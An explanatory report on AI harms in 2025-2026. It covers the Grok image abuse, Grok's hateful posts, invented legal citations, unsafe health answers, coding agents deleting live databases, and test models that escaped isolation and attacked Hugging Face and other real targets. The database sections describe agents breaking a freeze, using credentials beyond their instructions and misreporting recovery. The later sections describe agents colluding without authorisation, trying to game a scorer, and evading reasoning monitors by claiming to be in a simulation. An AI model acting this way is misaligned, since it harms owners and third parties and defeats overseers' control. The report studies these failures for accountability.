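The people in the photographs bear most of the harm. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI in November 2026. She alleges that X users had Grok alter images of her to remove her hijab, dress her in lingerie and write a racial slur on her forehead. She also says that when she reported the images, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarises her allegations, which remain unproven.

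### How many images were there?

Three groups analysed the images separately. Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, used one AI model to find images of women and another to find sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group whose researchers had posed as 13-year-olds to test ChatGPT, estimated totals from a random sample. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, covers images mostly from before the surge.

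| Group | Images examined | Finding | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | At least 41 per cent were sexualised images of women | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 20,000, from December 29 to January 8 | 65 per cent were sexualised images of men, women or children | About 3 million of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from December 25 to January 1 | 53 per cent showed people in minimal attire, most of them women | None given |

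The first two estimates are closer than their totals suggest. In a random sample of 20,000, chance would move CCDH's 65 per cent by less than one point either way, so the gap must come mainly from what each group counted. The Times counted only women and describes its estimate as conservative. CCDH counted everyone, and its definition included people in underwear or swimwear. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* gives CCDH's figure for women alone as almost two million, which is close to the Times's estimate. A separate analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh, which TechSpot reported in January, put the sexualised share higher, at 85 per cent.

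The number of images showing children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, about 0.5 per cent of its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That scales up to about 23,000 images, but with only 101 cases in the sample, the true total could plausibly be between 19,000 and 28,000, even if CCDH judged every age correctly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000, although the total could be lower.

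AI Forensics found people who appeared to be under 18 in 2 per cent of the images it examined, but not all of them were in minimal attire. In *Grok Unleashed*, the group's original data report, Bouchaud (2026) manually identified 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire.

None of these figures is a count of victims. CCDH did not examine the requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell who had consented, and its three million images may include some that people requested of themselves. One person can also appear in many images. Still, 95 per cent of the posts that tagged Grok in AI Forensics' data were replies to someone else, so a large share of the images probably showed people who had not asked for them. The three definitions of "sexualised" also leave out some harm. An image that removed a woman's hijab but left her otherwise dressed would not meet any of them.

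### What did xAI check before launch?

xAI does not appear to have published any tests of the image editor from before it went live on X. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle read X's three reports and found that none of them assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The law also requires a separate report before a platform adds a feature that could greatly change its risks. Whether X produced one for Grok is among the questions in the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*.

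*Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Oregon sued in November 2026, alleging that Grok lacked adequate red-teaming before release, filters on requests and images, and independent evaluation. The company replied that its classifiers screen every request before Grok generates an image and check every image afterwards. It did not say whether they did so in December 2025. Test records from before the launch would settle much of this dispute, if they exist.

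X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. Two of the newspaper's sources also said that xAI's safety team, which dealt with major harms such as cyberweapons, had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The broadcaster KEYT cited a source who said that Musk was unhappy about restrictions on the image generator at a meeting shortly before the surge. Three members of the safety team announced around the same time that they were leaving.

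These accounts come largely from anonymous sources, but they fit what happened. A tester could have found this fault with only a photograph and one sentence, whereas OpenAI had no test for GPT-4o's flattery. The case therefore supports the complaints about staffing and authority much more than the complaint about methods.

SpaceX blames users, saying they broke its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". That may be true of some of the most explicit material, but AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough to produce the images on X.

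### The restrictions and the legal response

On January 8 or 9, X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users. On January 14 it announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had by then fallen from about half to below 10 per cent. The paywall had changed who was requesting images, but the speed of the fall suggests that xAI could have built a workable filter before launch.

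The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, which kept producing sexual images. In February, Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised pictures of people even after Reuters' testers warned that the subjects had not consented, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026).

X and xAI also report suspected child exploitation to an American clearing house, and their reports rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. Oregon presents the rise as evidence against Grok's safeguards, but the reports concern suspected exploitation in general, and a company that searches harder will also report more. Oregon makes a stronger point about the quality of the reports, saying that xAI had submitted more than 135,000 since the start of 2025 and that fewer than a tenth initially gave investigators enough information to act on.

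Governments reacted within days. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on January 12. Four days later, California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop the creation and distribution of such images, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). Investigations have taken much longer. The European Commission's case was still open in December. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its case on January 12, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open in October, with no provisional finding. Ofcom has narrowed the case to illegal content so that it can move faster. It can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

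In the United States, the City of Baltimore (2026) sued in March, and on November 23 Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. Both states argue under consumer protection law that the companies misled the public about Grok's safeguards. More than a dozen individuals have also sued. In September a federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In Britain, the MP Jess Asato has sued, and the company argues that an obviously fictitious image cannot breach anyone's privacy. If courts accept that argument, victims will have to rely on newer laws.

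Some of those laws now exist. From August 1, 2026, Minnesota banned apps and websites that generate sexualised images of people without their consent, and xAI failed to block the law in court, as TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reported. An EU ban on such tools took effect at the start of December.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

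Six months before the image surge, Grok's account on X had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". On July 12, 2025, xAI blamed a change to the code that assembles Grok's instructions on X, not the underlying model. The change brought back old instructions, which told Grok not to worry about offending people who were politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The instruction to match tone would push the model towards a hateful reply when the post was hateful.

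The change was live for about 16 hours before xAI fixed the fault. The company described experiments it ran afterwards to find the lines responsible, but it did not describe any test run before the change. Testing a few dozen replies to hostile posts would probably have exposed the problem. The explanation also comes only from xAI, which had just added a line to Grok's published instructions about not shying away from politically incorrect claims. It deleted that line on July 8.

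xAI had good reason to expect trouble of this kind. In May 2025 Grok had begun inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions, and it promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring. The July posts came less than two months later.

The people harmed were mostly third parties: Jewish people who saw Grok's posts on X, and a few private individuals whom it abused by name at users' request. The posts are well documented, but there is no public count of them, and nobody has measured their effect on readers.

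### Invented court cases

A language model writes by predicting plausible text, so it can produce a correctly formatted citation, with a case name, court and page number, for a ruling that never existed. OpenAI warned users about false answers when it launched ChatGPT in 2022. Lawyers have had a specific warning since June 2023, when a New York judge fined two of them and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

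The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such cases. According to the software vendor Vaquill, it contained 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), an article from around June, gives a total of 1,600, so the database grew by more than a third in roughly four months.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, though he makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. This makes the database an unusually reliable count of detected cases. It misses any invention that nobody noticed, or that a lawyer withdrew before the judge ruled on it. It also depends on volunteers to send in decisions, which may partly explain why two-thirds of the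 entries are American. The growth in entries could reflect more false citations, more judges checking for them, or both.

When a lawyer cites rulings that a chatbot invented, the opposing party pays for the hours spent looking for them, and the court loses time as well. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January 2026 that fake rulings could also harm the reputation of judges whose names appear on them. The worst outcome is that a court bases a decision on a false citation. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that relied on cases apparently invented by AI. An appeals court threw the order out in June 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500.

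Sanctions have become heavier. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were false. Two months earlier, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines were not deterring anyone.

Specialised tools reduce the problem but do not remove it. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested research products that search a legal database before they answer, and found errors in 17 to 33 per cent of responses, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes. Many of these errors were misreadings of real cases, which are harder to spot than invented cases because a lawyer can check in a minute whether a case exists but has to read it to learn whether it supports the argument.

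### Wrong answers about health

Most medical answers from chatbots don't get the kind of check that a judge or opposing party gives a legal citation. Researchers have therefore measured how often chatbots give bad medical advice, which is easier than finding the people it injured.

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos and colleagues asked four chatbots 222 questions of the kind patients ask. Doctors graded the 888 answers and judged between 5 and 13 per cent of them unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Anthropic's Claude had the lowest rate of unsafe answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 had the highest.

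Chatbots that can identify a medical condition may still fail to help the people who use them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots or, in the control group, whatever source they normally would. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when given the full scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, and were no better than the control group at choosing what to do next. Users often left out important details and the chatbots mixed good suggestions with bad ones, problems that testing the models alone would have almost entirely missed.

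Products built for health have failed too. In early 2026, a team at Mount Sinai in New York, led by Ashwin Ramaswamy, tested ChatGPT Health with scenarios written by clinicians. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of the emergencies. It recognised textbook cases such as strokes, but for some dangerous complications of diabetes it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two. The companies have released stronger models since all three studies, so today's error rates may be lower, but better medical knowledge alone would not fix the problem that Bean and colleagues found.

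Documented injuries are still individual cases. In the clearest one, a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) reports that he developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. Blood tests confirmed the poisoning, but ChatGPT's part in it rests on his own account, and his doctors never saw the conversation. When they put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, it suggested bromide without a specific health warning. The lawsuits over drug doses and epilepsy medication may produce better evidence.

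Wrong health answers usually harm the user, or a child or relative the user is looking after. The companies could foresee the risk, since OpenAI was already testing its models' answers on health before the GPT-4o update. Nobody has measured how often people act on a wrong answer. Most may ignore it, check it with a doctor or recover anyway, so we cannot calculate the number of injuries from an error rate of 5 or 13 per cent.

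## What harm have AI agents done?

An AI agent acts on its own output, so it can delete a database before anyone has read its plan, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually does no damage until somebody acts on it. The best-documented harm from agents used by customers is of this kind: lost data and hours of downtime. The most serious agent incidents of 2026 happened during tests by AI companies and their evaluators, when models attacked real organisations.

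### Deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's AI agent, which builds software from written requests. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that the agent should change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database anyway, with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

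The agent erred in breaking the freeze and misinforming Lemkin about recovery. But the freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent could still change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which would limit the damage from the same mistake to a test copy. He said Replit would also improve its restore function and build a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

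Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking". Such confessions get a lot of attention but are poor evidence of what caused the failure, because a model generates them afterwards in the same way as any other answer, and an apology is a likely reply to an angry user. Records of the commands the agent ran are much more reliable.

A similar deletion in April 2026 hit PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. Its developer, Jer Crane, had given a routine task to Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a practice copy of the system when a credential failed to match, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026). Instead of asking Crane, it found an access token (a kind of password for programs) in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database in nine seconds.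 Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them, according to Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026).

The model guessed when it should have asked, and how much damage the guess could do depended on the token and on Railway, the company that hosted the database. Railway's post-mortem, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, acknowledges that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, partly because Railway had not made the narrower options obvious. A person who deleted a database on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the request directly had no such protection. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable.

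An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". Railway later recovered all the data, so the lasting loss was smaller than early accounts suggested. Railway now delays all such deletions by 48 hours, however the request arrives.

The third case comes from *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, a post-mortem by Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses. In February 2026 he was using Anthropic's Claude Code to set up a second website. Claude sensibly advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He was also using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services according to a file listing what exists. That file was on his old computer,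 so Terraform created duplicates of services he already had.

Grigorev asked Claude to remove only the duplicates. He then gave it an archive from the old computer, and Claude replaced the current file with the archive's older one, which listed the live course platform. When Claude said it would delete everything on the list, he thought this sounded logical and let it continue. The command erased two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon's cloud service found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

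Claude erred by deleting everything on the list without checking what it contained. Grigorev blames himself for letting an agent run such commands, never fully testing his backups and leaving the database so easy to delete. He now reviews each plan and runs the commands himself. He also keeps backups that a single command cannot erase, and an automatic process restores one every night to check that it works.

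Amazon disputes that AI caused a December 2025 outage of a service that shows its cloud customers their spending. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and began when engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls", not AI, according to The Decoder. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second such event affecting its cloud business "entirely false". Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

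In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated a newspaper's claim that an agent had erased a finished season of *The Challenge*, a competition show from the Swedish broadcaster TV4. The backup had failed, so the editors had to start again from the raw footage. TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor".

Human error and AI error can both contribute to the same event, though Amazon and TV4 present them as alternatives. The PocketOS agent's guess would have failed harmlessly if the agent had had narrower access, but a careful engineer with the same access would probably have stopped to ask. Access is easier to fix than wrong guesses, because a company can limit it in an afternoon and nobody can yet train a model that never guesses wrongly. Recovering lost data may be harder than it looks from the published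 cases, since people who lost their data for good have less reason to write about it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the internet, but the isolation failed. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, also took part.

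The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. OpenAI (2026) had earlier disclosed that the models had used four accounts on four other services.

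OpenAI asked METR and the non-profit Redwood Research to investigate the events of July 7 to 13. They found that about 1,200 agents, each a separate running copy of a model, had exchanged some 70,000 messages without authorisation, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Of the 17,600 actions Hugging Face counted during the attack, most "went nowhere", according to Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

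The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13. Hugging Face had detected it without OpenAI's help and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on July 20 it connected them to the breach. It disclosed the connection publicly on July 21.

OpenAI already had software that could have shortened this delay. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct, covered many of its main training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is probably a best case, because OpenAI improved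 the monitors with the benefit of hindsight, and the July version might have done worse.

Because it comes from the company itself, OpenAI's investigation of its agents is some of the strongest evidence available that a developer had warnings and did not act on them adequately. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to the agents but decided that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team closed some of the gaps and let testing resume. The leaders handling the outage did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May.

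OpenAI isolated the research model and paused some training, the first of several pauses that year. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule directly addresses the June 27 failure by requiring a pause when staff are unsure.

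Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its technical report in August, without the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company earlier that week.

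### Tracing the causes of an agent incident

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell et al., 2025) sorts the causes of an event like this into three groups. *System factors* concern how developers built the model and the product around it, including its training and filters. *Contextual factors* concern the situation, such as the task, the available tools and any text the agent reads while working. *Cognitive errors* are the agent's mistakes in understanding or deciding, which are the easiest to see but result from the other two.

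| Type of cause | In the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| System factors | Training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their surroundings; the tests ran without the instructions and filters that OpenAI uses in its products |
| Contextual factors | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks; some agents could reason for far longer than any customer's version; other agents urged them on |
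| Cognitive errors | Agents believed that the scoring program would check how they had found an answer, but OpenAI's version did not; one agent took another's "GO" as permission |

The errors in the last row explain an odd feature of the case. OpenAI first reported that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how to make the scoring program accept them. The agents gained nothing from breaking into another company, not even higher test scores.

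Correcting that false belief might have prevented this attack, but the model's training would still have rewarded cheating, and the model would still have faced tasks it could not solve. OpenAI wrote that the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. It now trains models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible.

The framework sorts causes, but measuring how much each contributed takes an experiment. OpenAI ran one after the breach, adding the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT to a similar test. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This is good evidence that the missing safeguards mattered a great deal, though the result comes from OpenAI's own test and a model may behave differently in a real situation.

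Some causes also fit two categories. Ezell and colleagues give the example of the reward used in training, which is part of the system but also encodes the goal of a task. This overlap matters little if the aim is to find something to fix. Getting records of what the agent did and what tools it had is a bigger obstacle for investigators. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. For PocketOS, the public has Crane's account, Railway's post-mortem and the agent's confession.

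### Tests that reached real targets

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, UK AISI found a similar problem in its own tests of whether models could break into a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, so that they could fetch tools as a real attacker would, and had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. UK AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs.

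Two of the 19 involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, software that anyone can use and propose changes to. Only the judgement of the project's developer, who refused the change, kept the code out. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that UK AISI found no resulting harm.

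UK AISI discovered the incident on July 28 and contained it within about an hour. The test had begun on July 25, so some of the activity may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. The institute had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack, but not what they could do on the internet, and it considers this omission a possible cause. It has since checked about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour and is adding live monitoring to future tests.

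Models being tested at Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, had internet access by mistake, although their instructions stated that they had none. OpenAI (2026) reported that the fictional target in one test happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one. It then used credentials it had found to operate the site. Irregular paused the tests and found no effect beyond the site's own data.

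Anthropic has described four incidents with the same kind of misconfiguration, all in tests built by one outside partner that it did not name. Irregular had told OpenAI about related incidents involving other companies' models. Unlike the UK AISI case, some of the incidents Anthropic described did real damage. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

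Anthropic judged these cases more harshly as it learned more. In July it wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything was a simulation. It later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models.

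The earliest of the four incidents dates from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. A later search of about 481 million found nothing else as serious. The filters on Claude Fable 5, the public version, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic tested. But a newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. OpenAI plans to rely more on such monitors, which could fail in the same way.

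### Is public release still the main threshold?

After the Hugging Face breach, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote that external deployment was "no longer the important barrier for harm", Axios reported. He argues that a capable model can do damage before release. The older view is that danger begins at release, because until then a model can only answer its testers.

The Hugging Face case fits his argument. The model that did most of the damage was never going to be released, so giving testers more time before a launch would not have prevented the damage. Rules tied to release can also miss such a model. Europe's reporting rules may not apply to it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

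In the other tests, the models were already available to some users. GPT-5.6 Sol was public when UK AISI tested it, and selected organisations could use Mythos 5. These tests differed from ordinary use because the evaluators had removed the safeguards, told the models to hack something and left them connected to the internet. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. If so, a company can avoid much of this danger without a better way to judge a model's aims.

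Hobbhahn was also writing about a "smart misaligned model", and it is debatable how closely these models fit that description. The models ignored limits and signs of harm, which Anthropic and OpenAI both call misalignment. But Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the task. At OpenAI, some agents drifted from their own tasks to help the group, although the group's purpose was still to pass the test.

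Most of the harm that has reached ordinary people still comes from models that have been released. Crane and Grigorev lost their databases to commercially available products, and a chatbot can affect only those teenagers who have access to it. Hobbhahn is right that harm can now begin before release, but the evidence does not support treating release as unimportant. For hacking in particular, the case for checking models during training and internal use is now strong. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models broke into real systems during testing, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI.

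### What agent developers disclose

Customers will usually find little published evidence of how an agent behaves when something goes wrong. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) draws on public information and correspondence with developers to document the legal terms, abilities, autonomy, interaction with other services, evaluation and safety of 30 widely used agents. The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

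*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had found the same imbalance a year earlier, with developers writing much more about what their agents could do than about safety. The two editions cover different sets of agents, so they cannot show whether any particular developer became more open. A developer that published nothing about safety tests may still have run them, but customers have no way to check.

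Many agents are products that one company builds on another's model, as Cursor did with Claude. The model's system card may show how often the model follows instructions, but the product and the customer's settings determine whether the agent can reach a live database. A test of the model alone would not have revealed that Crane's token could delete everything. Someone would have had to test the whole system, and in the PocketOS case the customer and three other companies each controlled part of it.

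Publishing more results would help customers compare products, but it would not have exposed the worst behaviour of 2026. Anthropic audits its models before release, publishes long system cards, and had already reported milder forms of the same recklessness. Its audits still did not reveal how far Mythos 5 would go, because none had included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether its targets were real.

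## Who keeps count of AI incidents, and what do the counts miss?

Most of the harm described so far became public because somebody sued, a journalist investigated or a company disclosed it. Four public records collect such cases. The largest has about twelve times as many entries as the AI Incident Database (AIID), and much of the difference arises because the two count different things.

### From event to entry

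The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs AIID, which relies on people at every step. Anyone can submit a source, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice. An editor decides whether it describes a specific event, whether an AI system helped cause that event, and whether the harm went beyond ordinary inconvenience. If AIID already has an entry for the event, the editor adds the source to it. Otherwise the editor writes a new entry, with a date and a description of about 500 characters.

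*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Courts have yet to answer that question in the lawsuits over suicides. The database does not try to settle it, so an entry about a death is evidence of a public allegation, not that a chatbot caused the death.

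*Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database (AIID) has run on a tight budget for eight years. Its traffic outgrew its free hosting in December 2025, and it began seeking sponsors among firms that sell risk and compliance services. Sponsors get early access to the data and direct input into the database's development. Their services look more valuable when incidents are numerous, which is a reason to watch how AIID uses their input.

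The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has automated the same work in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service called Event Registry collects more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes a summary from three of the articles and compares the event with the ten most similar entries to avoid listing it twice.

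The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The headline total in AIM, the OECD's monitor, includes both. The OECD does not check whether the news reports AIM draws on are true. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports the project.

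The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is another hand-curated collection. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the repository's definition of an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. The repository also lists controversies. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published in 2024 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described five databases, including AIID and AIAAIC, as relying mainly on volunteers, irregular donations and reports from the public.

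The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the incidents in AIID's reports by cause, type of harm and severity. MIT reports that the model agrees with a panel of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, which makes the labels fairly trustworthy. But the tracker doesn't collect incidents itself, so it misses any that AIID didn't record.

| Record | Who makes the entries | What it includes | Size |
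|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submitters and human editors | Alleged harm and near harm | About 1,600 entries at the end of July 2026 |
| OECD AIM | Language models working from news articles | Actual harm (incidents) and plausible future harm (hazards) | About 19,660 entries on December 5, 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Human curators | Sudden public events that cause or could cause harm, and controversies | At least 1,478 entries in early 2026 |
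| MIT tracker | A language model working from AIID's reports | The same events as AIID | 1,366 incidents in March 2026 |

The AIAAIC figure covers the entries that *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) analysed, so the full collection may be larger. The MIT figure comes from *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

### Why a bigger batch does not mean more harm

AIID added 109 entries from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, an increase of more than a third. This does not show that incidents rose by as much, because more than half of the 148 entries concern events from before May. One, an investment scam that used a deepfake of a British consumer champion, is dated January 2020.

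Each batch also depends on what the editors choose to look for. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led to a search of the local press there, working back through earlier months. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people and probably less than a tenth of the world's AI incidents. In the previous quarter, Atherton had searched news and fact-checking sites across the Balkans, and that batch includes medical scams from 2024 in Croatia and Bulgaria.

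Such searches improve the database but make its growth harder to interpret. They also change the counts for earlier years. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that AIID keeps revising these counts, so two charts of the same year can differ if their makers downloaded the data at different times.

Aviation has the same difficulty after decades of practice. NASA collects voluntary reports of safety problems from pilots and others. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), NASA merges multiple reports of the same event, as AIID does, but states that the reports cannot show how often problems happen or give a stable trend.

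### Why the OECD's total is so much larger

AIM grew from about 18,712 entries on October 31 to about 19,660 on December 5, or 27 a day. AIID added fewer than two a day between May and July.

Hazards account for part of the gap between the counts in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) and the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose rules exclude forecasts and general warnings from its incidents. Of nine AIM entries dated December 2, six were hazards. One was Elon Musk's warning that AI could wipe out humanity, another was the Greek prime minister telling students about deepfakes, and a third concerned Chinese companies training models on Nvidia desktop chips that US export rules allow. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM, against 1,460 entries in AIID. Even without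 the hazards, AIM was more than six times as large.

Repeated coverage of the same event also adds entries. AIM collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. AIM has hazard entries for Anthropic's Claude Mythos model on April 7 and April 25, although the second also covers a new development, unauthorised access to the model. An entry dated December 2, 2026 describes Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which the company reached in 2025.

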